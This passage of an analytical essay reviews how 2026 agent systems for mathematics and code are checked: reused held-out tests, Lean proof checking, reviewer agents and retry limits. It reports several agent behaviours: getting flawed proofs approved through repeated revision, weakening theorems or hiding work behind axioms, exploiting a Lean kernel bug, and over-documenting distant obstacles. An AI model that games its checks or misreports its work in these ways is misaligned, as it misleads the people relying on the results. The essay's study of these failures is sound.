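All candidates face the same tasks, which makes the exaggeration smaller. Easy tasks raise every candidate's score, so luck can favour one candidate over another only on tasks where their results differ. If each pair of candidates differs on 10% of the tasks, the part of the error specific to each candidate is √(0.1 / (2 × 53)), or about 3 points. The expected exaggeration then falls to between 2.6 and 4.2 points, which is still roughly half to three quarters of Arbor's 5.7-point lead over Claude Code. It would be smaller if one candidate was clearly better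 than the rest.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports the same protective effect for image classifiers, which give such similar answers that a test set stays useful for longer.

The Terminal-Bench merges must also have passed by small margins. Three merges raised the total from 37 to 41 tasks, and each had to add at least one, so if the final scores match those at the gate, two merges added one task and the other added two. One extra task out of 53 could easily be luck, and a lucky merge would distort later comparisons, as in the lock-in that Hu and Tang describe. *AutoLR* (2026) calls this effect the "KEEP ratchet".

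Jin and colleagues are inconsistent about how often they used this test. In their appendix, they say they ran the Terminal-Bench held-out set only once, after the search. If so, the score is not inflated, but the gate cannot have worked as they describe in the main text.

The competitors' scores may be inflated too. Codex and Claude Code received the same task description, which allowed them to run the held-out test after a "meaningful improvement" in development. Jin and colleagues do not report how often the two agents did so or whether they used the results to choose among candidates. The problem is minor for BrowseComp, because a gain of 22 points on 300 questions is far too large to come from choosing among a few candidates.

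### The reusable holdout

The simplest remedy is a third set of tasks, used once on the final program. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* recommends this and adds that the experimenters, not the agents, should do the scoring. But there are only 89 tasks, so a third set would make the other two even smaller.

Another remedy comes from adaptive data analysis, a branch of statistics that studies what happens when people choose their next question after seeing earlier answers from the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced Thresholdout, an algorithm that answers an analyst's questions without giving direct access to the held-out data. It computes each answer on both the development data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the development answer, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ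 by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise keeps any single held-out item from having much influence on the answers. The strength of this protection depends on 2*B*/(σ*n*), where *B* is the budget, σ the amount of noise and *n* the number of held-out items; lower values protect better. With a budget of seven, keeping this value at 1 requires a σ of about 0.26, or 26 percentage points, for 53 tasks, but only 0.14 points for 10,000 items. The method is therefore of no use for a test as small as Arbor's. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out items.

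A more recent method returns no scores at all. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns only whether the gate accepted a change. Suppose the gate tests one candidate per round. After *t* − 1 rounds with *p* acceptances, the decisions can have fallen in C(*t* − 1, *p*) different orders, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Each order leads to one particular next candidate, so one can count all the comparisons that could ever occur and divide the permitted risk of error among them. If α is the permitted risk of accepting even one useless change in the whole run, the share for each comparison is

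δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*)].

For the first candidate and α = 0.05, δ is 0.0125. The test counts only tasks on which the old and new versions get different results. If the new version is no better, the probability that it wins all *M* of these tasks is at most 1/2<sup>*M*</sup>. To pass, it must win at least seven tasks if it loses none, and at least nine if it loses one. Arbor's net gain over its whole Terminal-Bench run was four tasks, so this rule would have rejected every change.

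With more data, the rule works well. Sun and colleagues had a small language model improve a program that predicts forest types, in 200 rounds that reused the same 2,000 test items. In 30 runs, a gate that always accepted the best-scoring candidate made 75 false acceptances, almost 20% of all its acceptances, while their method made none. The final programs were about equally good, with gains of 7.04 and 7.02 points, so the stricter gate made the record more accurate but didn't improve the end product, as in Hu and Tang's experiments.

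Reusing a test may also do less harm in practice than in theory. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let Claude-based agents develop models on eight datasets and found no overfitting when the agents saw only validation scores. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did as well or slightly better. Overfitting appeared when the agents could access the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. In that setting, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

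Most of those validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, around a hundred times as many as Arbor's 53 tasks. The results still suggest that Arbor could easily be improved by hiding the held-out scores from the agents and telling them only whether a change was merged. This would limit what the agents can learn about the test, but picking the highest score would still favor lucky results.

### Épi and its fixed rule

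An exact check avoids the sampling problem. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Épi*, use one for their October 2026 agent, which explores on branches as Arbor does. Before each investigation, they fix the validity checks, the quantity to improve, the reference value *b* and the smallest gain that counts, δ. If a smaller value *f*(*x*) is better, a result *x* counts when it is valid and

*b* − *f*(*x*) ≥ δ.

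One task was to fit 34 regular pentagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible equilateral triangle. Épi started from a published arrangement in a triangle with sides of about 12.9814 and reduced them to 12.9756. A program checks that no pentagons overlap or stick out of the triangle. Running this check thousands of times doesn't make a lucky result more likely, because the answer does not depend on a sample of tasks. The agent could still exploit a flaw in the check, as AlphaEvolve did.

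Épi set 120 records under such rules, 97 of them for geometric packings. A second language model reviews the agent's progress and critiques its interpretation of the evidence, but a result counts only if it passes the fixed check. Huang and colleagues do not measure how much the review contributes to the records. They switched it off in Épi-turbo, a lighter version for short programming tasks, because its overhead outweighed its benefit.

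Épi-turbo also handles its held-out test differently from Arbor. It picks the best program on two development examples and runs only that program, once, on four held-out ones, so the choice cannot inflate the final score. On 30 tasks, its total score was 5.4% higher than that of Codex with the same language model, at 64% of the cost. The advantage came from faster programs, although Codex found the better solution on 61 of 119 comparable examples and Épi-turbo on 18. One of Épi-turbo's 120 held-out runs gave an invalid solution, a fault that had not appeared on the two development examples.

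For theorems, a fixed program can check only part of the work. Épi proved a new case of Tuza's conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must delete from a network to destroy all its triangles. A program checked 18,444 certificates, each covering a finite range of networks. The theorem covers infinitely many networks, and the program does not check the written argument that gets from the certificates to the theorem.

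## Formalizing a textbook, where a proof checker guards the main library

A proof checker can also check the kind of written argument that Épi's program left unchecked, once someone has translated it into a formal language. In Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs, a small core program called the kernel checks the proofs. If the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether agents found it by guessing or with faulty search software. *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls this property the de Bruijn criterion.

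### What the kernel checks

An accepted proof shows that one exact statement follows from Lean's axioms, any axioms the project has added, and the definitions the statement uses. Many of those definitions come from mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that acceptance does not show that the statement matches the theorem its author had in mind, or that the result is new or important.

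An author can also leave a gap by writing the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning, or assume the hard part as an axiom. Software can easily detect both. A tool called comparator, available through Lean's package index, Reservoir, checks a solution against a list of permitted axioms and a separate file that contains the theorem.

The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about repeatedly halving and tripling whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report, according to a passage quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug also worked against comparator. A second, independently written checker did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof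 could exploit separate bugs in both. Exploiting the July bug took a deliberately malicious program, so honest mistakes are unlikely to trigger it, but an agent that searches for anything the kernel will accept is a greater risk.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Suppose an agent has to formalize the claim that the square of every negative whole number is positive. It declares *n* as a natural number and adds the assumption *n* < 0. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so no *n* meets the assumption, and any conclusion follows. The same one-line proof works even for an absurd conclusion:

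```lean
theorem square_of_negative (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n ^ 2 = 7 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The kernel is right to accept this, because the theorem is about numbers that do not exist.

Other statements are true but too weak. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026), agents turned a textbook theorem about certain *n* × *n* matrices of any size into seven theorems, one for each *n* from 1 to 7. All seven proofs are valid, but they don't establish the original theorem for larger *n*.

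A false statement is less dangerous because no agent can prove it and add the proof to the library. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about sets of matrices that are closed under multiplication and inverses. Such a set should contain the identity matrix. But mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every assumption and lacks the identity. Agents could still waste days trying to prove this statement.

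### Thirty thousand agents and one library

In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had agents translate a 500-plus-page graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics into Lean. They chose the book because mathlib has the tools the book needs but little of its content, so the agents could not simply copy existing proofs. In one week, about 30,000 agents running Claude 4.5 Opus wrote 130,000 lines of code with some 5,900 definitions and theorems, including all 340 that the researchers had listed as targets.

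The researchers estimate the cost at about $100,000, or $300 per target, which they think is no more than the salaries of a team of human experts. The estimate depends on how much of the repeated input the provider discounted, which their logs do not record. Without any discount, the cost would have been $430,000.

A *sketcher* agent first turned a chapter into formal statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. *Prover* agents then filled the gaps, each in its own worktree, and submitted changes of around 100 lines. A change could enter the main branch only if it met four conditions:

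- It merged without conflicts.
- The whole library compiled with the change included.
- A mathematical reviewer agent agreed that the statements matched the book.
- An engineering reviewer agent approved the naming, documentation and structure.

A rejection by either reviewer ended the submission. If a reviewer asked for changes, the author could revise and resubmit up to ten times.

A prover that got stuck could open an issue by adding a short text file to a shared folder. Each *maintainer* agent took one issue and could edit many files to resolve it. For example, it could replace a placeholder definition with the real one and repair every proof that relied on it. Changes to the issue folder went through the same two reviews as changes to the code.

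| Outcome | Agents | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged | 3,490 | 20% |
| Approved but never merged | 589 | 2% |
| Ran out of review rounds or turns | 987 | 8% |
| Blocked by another problem | 4,668 | 10% |
| Submitted nothing | 14,192 | 9% |
| Aborted | 6,120 | 52% |

The 13,602 reviewers write no code, so they presumably make up most of the agents that submitted nothing. Of the other 16,444 agents, about one in five got a change merged. The largest loss came from agents that were cut off, mostly by timeouts and restarts early in the run rather than by anything mathematical. These agents used over half of all tokens.

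Reviewers used only 6% of the tokens, and waiting to merge was a bigger problem than the reviews. The system merged one change at a time. While a change waited, others altered the main branch, so its author often had to update it and queue again. Some agents gave up and filed issues instead. The system then launched more maintainers to resolve those issues, which made the queue longer. On average, about 21 changes an hour reached the main branch, compared with roughly 180 in Cursor's browser project, but this main branch always compiled. Mathlib's maintainers shorten such queues by testing several changes together and splitting the batch only if it fails.

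### Rabbit holes, duplicates and broken definitions

Agents also proved theorems that nobody had asked for. Their instructions were to skip results that the book only cites or mentions in passing. But once an agent added such a statement to the library without marking it as cited, provers treated the missing proof as a task. The researchers call these detours "rabbit holes". One began with a formula for counting the ways to cover a board with dominoes, and led agents to start developing a whole theory that isn't in the book. The library kept growing this way until the researchers changed the agents' prompts, which started a clean-up. They do not report how much of the work was unnecessary.

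Correct work can also be redundant. Agents working on three chapters defined the same kind of partition (a way of splitting a number into parts) three times. When they noticed, they wrote a shared definition, which temporarily brought the total to four. Two chapters switched to it. The third had 8,000 lines built on its own version, so the agents proved the two definitions equivalent and kept both. The kernel accepts two correct definitions of the same thing, and it cannot check whether a theorem belongs in the library.

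The Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for swapping certain entries in a table of numbers, caused more trouble. The book takes five pages to define it and prove that it works. Agents wrote two wrong versions. Provers proved the lemmas that happened to be true for the broken version. When a lemma was false, they filed issues with counterexamples but did not trace the fault to the definition. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the gate made this worse, because reviewers resisted changes that would break existing code.

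The researchers interrupted the run a few times and had separate agents report in depth on what was blocking each remaining target. Stricter prompts did not always help. When agents had to document every obstacle, some became "LLM bureaucrats" that explained at length why a distant problem kept them from working. Looser prompts led agents to take more initiative but also to duplicate more work. Gloeckle and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents more freedom at the start and tightening the rules towards the end.

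They spot-checked key statements and were confident in the overall result, but warned that some individual statements might be unfaithful to the book. Meek and colleagues later tested this by having a language model compare 1,438 of the library's formal statements with the originals. The model judged 18% to be different, although a mathematical reviewer should have approved each one. In a second test, one model translated the Lean code back into English without seeing the book, and another compared the translation with the original and judged 19% to be different.

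These rates are probably somewhat too high. Two of the auditors checked ten of the model's "different" verdicts on their own Lean project and agreed with eight. If the same held for the combinatorics library, about 200 statements, or 14%, would be unfaithful. The auditors' project, on numerical analysis, had no gaps or added axioms, yet the model judged 42% of its statements "different". The project's agents could not commit code that failed to compile, but no reviewer had to approve the statements first. The lack of review may explain part of the higher rate, though the auditors' explanation is that mathlib covers much less of numerical analysis.

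### MechMath's scratch files

*MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 system with stronger barriers around the library. One agent writes the formal statement, and a reviewer agent compares it with the source. Once the reviewer approves the statement, the system stores a snapshot of it. Other agents then work on a proof in scratch files, and only one agent, the Integrator, may move finished proofs into the library. A program compares each theorem with its snapshot, so an agent cannot quietly weaken a theorem to make it provable.

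Another agent, the Regulator, audits the library after each round of work for altered statements and duplicate definitions, the faults that accumulated in the textbook project. That project also had agents scanning for duplication, but Gloeckle and colleagues found the agents' instructions too general to uncover the deeper problems. Cao and colleagues do not report how many faults the Regulator finds. Their single Integrator could also become a bottleneck at the scale of a textbook, as Cursor's integrator did.

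In one case, MechMath proved that every non-negative whole number is the sum of a triangular, a pentagonal and a heptagonal number. (These numbers count the dots in triangular, pentagonal and heptagonal patterns.) The proof search used 137 agents, and the Lean version has over 3,500 lines. In the first draft, an agent hid a large computation behind a broad axiom. Lean's kernel accepts such axioms, but the reviewer agent sent the draft back. The final version still assumes, without a Lean proof, a classical theorem and the result of a finite computation that another program had checked.

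### Turing Agent's lessons and selective reviews

The system in *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) likewise fixes the main theorem before the search for a proof begins. An agent then splits the theorem into smaller claims and must prove in Lean that they together imply the theorem before anyone works on them. This prevents a common waste of effort, in which agents prove every part of a plan and then discover that the parts do not imply the theorem.

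Agents save to a shared pool useful lemmas, the conditions those lemmas need, and the causes of failed attempts. When a long conversation has to be shortened, the system supplies the records relevant to the current claim, so the agent does not have to rediscover them.

The main theorem always gets a review for meaning, but a smaller claim gets one only if the agent working on it asks, for example because it has introduced a new concept. Skipping the other reviews is sensible because, if the smaller claims are proved and imply the main theorem, the theorem holds even if one of them differs from what the author of the original proof meant. But a misread claim can still send agents in the wrong direction, and an agent that has misunderstood a claim may not realise that it should ask for a review.

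On 143 statements from theoretical computer science, 97 to 99% of Turing Agent's translations compiled, depending on the language model, but a separate model judged only 57 to 62% faithful. This faithfulness rate was 17 to 32 percentage points higher than that of the coding agent Claude Code with the same models. The advantage largely disappeared when the formal statement was given and only the proof was missing, with Turing Agent scoring 2 points higher than Claude Code with one model and 4 points lower with the other.

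Chen and colleagues also completed Lean proofs for three research results that OpenAI had released without full verification. One proof needed 108 auxiliary results. For another, the problem's title refers to number systems based on arithmetic modulo a prime, but the verified theorem is a companion result for systems such as the rational numbers. OpenAI's Lean code already contained the main argument for that case. Chen and colleagues disclose this, but a reader who sees only the title and a successful check would assume a different theorem had been verified.

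Neither MechMath nor Turing Agent reports an ablation, so the value of the scratch files, the library audit, the pool of lessons and the selective reviews is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave a GPT-5.2 agent different combinations of tools for translating 227 textbook statements into Lean. Feedback from Lean raised the share that compiled by 49 points, but the share that compiled and that two language models judged faithful rose by only 27. An agent that sees only compiler errors can change a statement's meaning while getting it to compile. When the agent had every tool, the models rejected 67 of its compiling translations, and human reviewers confirmed 54 of those as real errors.

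### How much error the search can afford

Agents can fail in almost every attempt to prove a fixed statement without making the final proof any less reliable. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, they need 1/*p* attempts on average. The average agent in the textbook project cost about $3.30, so a theorem that took 100 agents would cost about $330.

A noisy test does not allow this. If it accepts a faulty candidate with probability α, the chance of at least one false acceptance among *k* independent faulty candidates is

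1 − (1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With α = 5% and *k* = 100, this chance is 99.4%. With the kernel, α is close to zero, and the chance stays small even after thousands of failures. But if agents may also change the statement or its definitions, more attempts make them more likely to find an easier theorem that passes. For results without a formal proof, reviewer agents have to judge the argument itself, as in DeepMind's AI co-mathematician.

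People still have to read the definitions and main statements and decide which theorems are worth proving. For the textbook, they have to read 340 targets and the definitions those targets depend on, rather than 130,000 lines. At ten minutes each, the targets alone would take about 57 hours.

AI reviewers can narrow down what people need to read, but their warnings become less informative as translations improve. Let *e* be the share of statements that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong statements that the reviewer misses and *f* the share of sound statements that it rejects. Zhang and colleagues give the share of rejections that are real errors as

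*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

If *m* and *f* are both 10%, the share of rejections that are real errors is 79% when 30% of statements are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are wrong. In the second case, a person checking the rejections from 1,000 statements would read about 108 to find nine errors, and a tenth error would remain in the library. Newer models may already be close to this case. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a closer review, also by language models, found real errors in only four. However, the models may have seen the source textbooks in training, since they are public, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

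## DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, where AI reviewers decide what is finished

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary prose, which a proof checker cannot verify. In the AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, reviewer agents decide whether such proofs hold. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI co-mathematician* as a workbench where a mathematician directs a team of agents running on standard Gemini models. The system does not use a proof checker, though they suggest adding one.

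### From a question to a working paper

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the system with a variant of the moving sofa problem. The sofa must get around both left-hand and right-hand corners in a corridor, and a mathematician wants to prove an upper bound on its area.

The mathematician talks to the *project coordinator*, an agent that first asks what kind of bound the mathematician wants, then drafts a research question and a list of goals. Once the mathematician approves these, the project coordinator opens a *workstream* for each goal. In this example, one searches the literature, one designs a computer search and proves that it would give a valid bound, and one runs the search. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can assign work to specialised agents. All agents save their work in a shared file system, so the third workstream can use the code from the second. The mathematician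 can look at what any agent is doing and step in at any time.

Each workstream produces a "working paper", a mathematical write-up with margin notes. One note might record that a shortcut in the search came from the mathematician and the starting bound from a particular paper. Highlighting and notes also mark passages that the reviewers and the coordinator could not agree on. These marks matter because mathematicians tend to associate good typesetting with rigour, and language models can typeset a faulty proof perfectly.

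### When work counts as finished

A coding agent may mark a program as finished only after its tests pass and a reviewer agent has accepted both the code and the expected answers in the tests. Without the check on the expected answers, an agent could copy its program's output into the tests and pass every time.

Several reviewer agents read each report for content and style, and they can check its references, code output and logic. Every reviewer must approve the report, and the same reviewers read it in every round. If the workstream coordinator cannot satisfy them, it can escalate the problem to the project coordinator. The system then marks the workstream as unfinished and shows the mathematician the report with a warning.

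In the sofa example, the search is too slow and the reviewer keeps rejecting the code. The project coordinator tells the mathematician what went wrong and asks for a better way to rule out cases. The failed attempt stays in the shared files permanently, so that agents and the mathematician can plan new workstreams around it. Finished reports make up the verified record, but the mathematician can read the unfinished ones too.

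### How a rejected proof settled an open problem

The Kourovka Notebook is a collection of unsolved problems about groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo. The eight symmetries of a square form a group, for example. A *presentation* describes a group by a few basic operations and some equations, called relations, that they obey. For the square, one can take a quarter turn σ and a flip τ with the relations

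σ<sup>4</sup> = 1, τ<sup>2</sup> = 1, τ<sup>−1</sup>στ = σ<sup>3</sup>.

Without the first relation, the other two describe a group with 16 elements. If the last relation is instead τ<sup>−1</sup>στ = σ<sup>−1</sup>, the three relations describe the same eight symmetries, but removing any one of them gives an infinite group. Such a presentation is called *just finite*. Problem 21.10 in the Notebook is whether every finite group has one.

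Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, gave this problem to the AI co-mathematician, which opened one workstream to prove the claim and another to disprove it. Agents found two presentations that were not "just finite", and then a general way to make more. The coordinator recognised that this did not refute the claim, because the same group can have other presentations. It sent the reviewers a report with a sharper conjecture. During the discussion, a reviewer agent noticed a method that could prove the original claim. The coordinator began writing up that proof instead, but a reviewer found a gap that the agents could not close.

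The idea was to replace each relation *r* = 1 with a new basic operation *b* and two relations:

*r*<sup>−1</sup>*br* = *b*<sup>2</sup> and *b*<sup>−1</sup>*rb* = *r*<sup>2</sup>.

Together, these force both *r* and *b* to equal 1, so the group stays the same. With only one of them, the group should become infinite. If the first remains, the result is two groups joined along a shared part, the powers of *r*, and it is infinite as long as each group also contains something outside that part. One of the two is the group given by the original presentation without *r* = 1. The agents did not know what to do if that group contained only powers of *r*.

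The system marked the proof as incorrect, but Lackenby read it anyway and found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy". When he read the reviewer's critique, he saw how to close the gap. *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation* (Lackenby, 2026) shows that in the problematic case the original group must be cyclic, meaning that all its elements are powers of a single element, and gives a separate presentation for cyclic groups. The proof in fact failed only for the group with one element, because setting *r* to 1 in a group that contains only powers of *r* leaves a single element.

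The system confirmed the repair and wrote up the proof. Lackenby generalised the result and uploaded his version for a final review, which found two minor issues. A human referee later noticed that the proof could cover more classes of groups.

The reviewer was right to reject the draft, but deleting it would have lost a nearly complete solution. Lackenby needed the draft for its idea and the critique to find the gap, so a system should keep rejected work visible along with the reasons for rejecting it. Recognizing the draft's value also took an expert, and Lackenby says the system works best when the user knows the area. Zheng and colleagues chose this case to show what the system can do. They mention that other users found the system less effective, but they don't report how many rejected drafts a mathematician reads for each one worth saving.

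Two other users described different benefits. Gergely Bérczi noticed a key insight about his conjectures because of a margin note in a finished report, and could then ask about it in the chat. Semon Rezchikov learned quickly that one approach would not work, and said he could easily have spent a week on it.

### The FrontierMath result

Epoch AI tested the system without a mathematician's help on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. DeepMind's developers did not see the problems. The system solved 23 of 48 (48%), a record at the time, including three that no system had solved before. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind most of its agents, had scored 19% on its own. The previous best score, reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, was 38%, by GPT-5.4 Pro.

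It is unclear how much the reviews contributed to the 29-point gain, because the system also used more computation. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the standard test cuts a model off at one million tokens. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit. It could also use literature search and a more powerful reasoning system, Gemini Deep Think.

Extra attempts alone could have a large effect. If a model had a 19% chance of solving each problem and made three independent attempts, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.81<sup>3</sup> = 47% of the problems. This estimate is too generous, because some problems are much harder than others and someone still has to pick out the right answer. Reviewers can help with that, but measuring their contribution would require a run without them using the same amount of computing, which Zheng and colleagues do not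 report. They do describe one combinatorics problem from an internal benchmark on which reviewers caught several logical errors and the agents corrected them. Other models had made similar errors on it.

Scores on this tier have since risen, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for that model. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so the 48% is from an older version of the test.

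### Approval by persistence

An agent that needs every reviewer's approval can keep revising its work until they all approve. Zheng and colleagues report that when an agent cannot repair a flawed argument, it sometimes produces a version that still has the flaw but gets past the reviewers because they no longer notice it. Human readers can also find such arguments hard to untangle. Zheng and colleagues call this problem relatively rare but give no rate.

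Chance alone can produce such approvals, just as a noisy test eventually accepts a faulty candidate. If a reviewer passes a flawed argument 5% of the time and its verdicts are independent, an agent that submits 20 flawed versions gets at least one approved with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.64. The number of attempts matters as much as the reviewer's error rate:

| Chance of passing a flawed version | After 3 tries | After 10 tries | After 20 tries |
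| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 17% | 43% | 84% | 98% |

The last row is realistic for some AI graders. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,000 AI-written solutions to competition problems. The strict grader gave a high mark to 17% of the solutions that human graders had marked down. A more lenient grader did so for 32%, even though it had a reference solution to compare against.

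Requiring several approvals helps a great deal if the reviewers make different mistakes. Three independent reviewers who each pass 5% of flawed versions would all approve a given flawed version about once in 8,000 times, and the chance that at least one of 20 flawed versions gets through would be about 0.25%. If all three miss the same flaws, they are no better than one reviewer, and the chance is 64% again.

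Reviewers that run on the same language model probably share blind spots. *QED* (2026) describes a proof-writing system that initially used one model both to write proofs and, in separate calls, to check them. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes an extreme case in which more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a claim that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

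The tries aren't independent either. If an agent resubmits the same text to a reviewer that remembers the flaw, its chances are lower than the table shows. But an agent that revises in response to each objection removes the signs that let the reviewer recognise the flaw. If the chance of passing starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each revision, the probability of approval within 20 tries is 96%, compared with 64% if the chance stays at 5%.

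Dang and colleagues call it a *cognitive well* when the solver and the grader settle on a wrong solution that both rate as basically correct. They examined a wrong solution from another system, which accepts a proof only after five approvals in a row. When they ran that system's checker on the solution 20 more times, it approved six times. At that rate, the chance of five approvals in a row is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 400. The system may go through 30 rounds in each of 100 parallel runs, so it has many chances to accept a wrong proof this way.

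The solution also benefited from a loophole in the checking. It said that the proof was incomplete and listed two partial results, and the checker apparently checked only whether those results were true. Once Dang and colleagues deleted the statement that the proof was incomplete, the checker rejected the solution all 20 times.

Repeated revision also got papers past AI reviewers in a simulated scientific conference. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had an agent write 100 papers, and AI reviewers rejected 22 of them. The agent revised those papers using the reviewers' comments, and all 22 passed after at most two revisions. Human judges who compared the papers with revised versions found improvement on only 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could have fixed. Rewriting could not fix another 56 problems. A language model had also predicted the papers' experimental results, so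 rewriting could not have made them sound. The experiment used DeepSeek models from 2025, and newer reviewers may be harder to satisfy.

How much harm a lenient reviewer does depends on how often the agents are right. In a model from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), each attempt is right with probability *r*, and the checker accepts a right answer with probability *c* and rejects a wrong one with probability *s*. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the accepted answer is right with probability

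*cr* / [*cr* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)].

If a reviewer accepts 90% of right attempts (*c*) and rejects 95% of wrong ones (*s*), then 95% of the attempts it accepts are right when half of all attempts are right, but only 27% when 2% are. *NOVA* (2026) argues that the same is true of discovery in general, where even a small rate of false acceptance can fill the record with faulty results as sound new ones become rarer. A reviewer that works well on textbook exercises may therefore be unreliable on open problems.

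### Reviews that never end

Reviewers and authors can also fail to agree. Zheng and colleagues describe endless cycles of revision and rejection, known as "death spirals", in which the agents' reasoning becomes increasingly detached from reality. Early users learned to recognise a workstream in this state and to trust its output less.

Requiring every reviewer to approve makes this more likely. The strict grader that Dang and colleagues tested marked 26% of good solutions too low. If three independent reviewers were equally strict, all three would approve a sound report only 40% of the time, and six would do so 16% of the time. The report would need an average of about two and a half rounds to pass three reviewers and about six rounds to pass six, assuming that no revision adds a new fault.

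Reviewers may also invent faults when there are no real ones left. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted five errors in each of 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. In the first round, the model found an average of 2.6 of the five errors and raised 5.2 false alarms. In the second, it also saw the author's answers to its questions, and it found another 0.4 real errors and raised another 3.2 false alarms. It found no further real errors in half of the texts. Some of its new complaints were about the author's answers instead of the text.

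If a coordinator has to resolve several errors that don't exist in every round, it may never finish, and its changes can damage correct parts. Song's experiment is small and does not include mathematical proofs. Its reviewers also had to list errors rather than decide whether a text was good enough, so the experiment does not measure how often a review loop would fail to end.

### Fresh reviewers, limits and escalation

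One remedy for approval by persistence is to use reviewers who have not seen the earlier drafts. Dang and colleagues go further by taking the doubtful step out of the proof and giving it and its negation to fresh agents as separate problems. If an agent proves the negation, the solver learns that its approach rests on a false claim. On 30 hard competition problems, the full method scored 55%, while a version that did not extract steps scored 34% even with a large computing budget.

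It is less clear that the benefit comes from hiding the original proof. Dang and colleagues tried to settle 73 such steps with and without the surrounding material. Agents settled 30 without it and 25 with it. They settled only 10 of those 30 again when they saw the earlier attempts, but they also settled 15 steps with the material that they had failed to settle without it, so much of the difference may be chance.

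Fresh reviewers can make endless loops worse. In Song's experiment, a second reviewer that had no information about the first review raised the most false alarms. A reviewer that stays with a report can check whether the author has answered its earlier objections, which may be a reason to keep the original reviewers during revision and add a fresh one only at the end.

Several reviewers can also read the same version, which is different from letting an agent submit new versions until one passes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) shows that repeated independent checks of one answer can make a verdict more reliable under certain conditions, but that this does not apply to trying new answers. Even for a single answer, a majority vote can be less reliable than one review. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40% of answers are right, and most wrong answers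 fool a reviewer three times out of four. With one review, 56% of accepted answers are right. With a majority vote over many reviews, only 50% are, because those wrong answers now pass almost every time. If three reviewers must all agree, as in the co-mathematician, the share rises to 70%. However, the example favors this rule because its right answers either pass every review or fail every one, so additional reviewers never reject a right answer by chance.

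Limiting retries gives a flawed argument fewer chances to pass review. If a reviewer passes 5% of flawed versions, the chance of a false acceptance is 14% with three tries, compared with 40% with the ten rounds that the textbook project allowed. A low limit will also end work on some arguments that one more revision would have repaired. When the reviewers' objections undermine the whole approach, further revision is pointless, and the system described in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) returns to exploration.

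If the system has to deliver an answer when it reaches the limit, as the co-mathematician did on FrontierMath when time ran out, it may present doubtful work as its result. Escalation lets it stop without approving or deleting anything, and a person can then decide whether the remaining objection is fatal or, as in Lackenby's case, easy to answer. However, this takes up experts' time. Zheng and colleagues note that a system can write a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while a human expert may need days to check it.

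## Stellar Colosseum, which judges when an idea is ready to be developed

The AI co-mathematician's reviewers judge reports that agents have already written. Stellar Colosseum, a Google Research system from September 2026 for mathematics and theoretical computer science, adds a check before the writing starts. Agents first develop rival strategies for proving a theorem, and a strategy has to pass a *readiness gate* before other agents turn it into a proof. *Stellar Colosseum* describes two later checks, each stricter than the one before:

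| Check | What must be settled | What may still be open | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readiness gate | The main idea and the structure of the proof | Hard lemmas with precise statements | More exploration |
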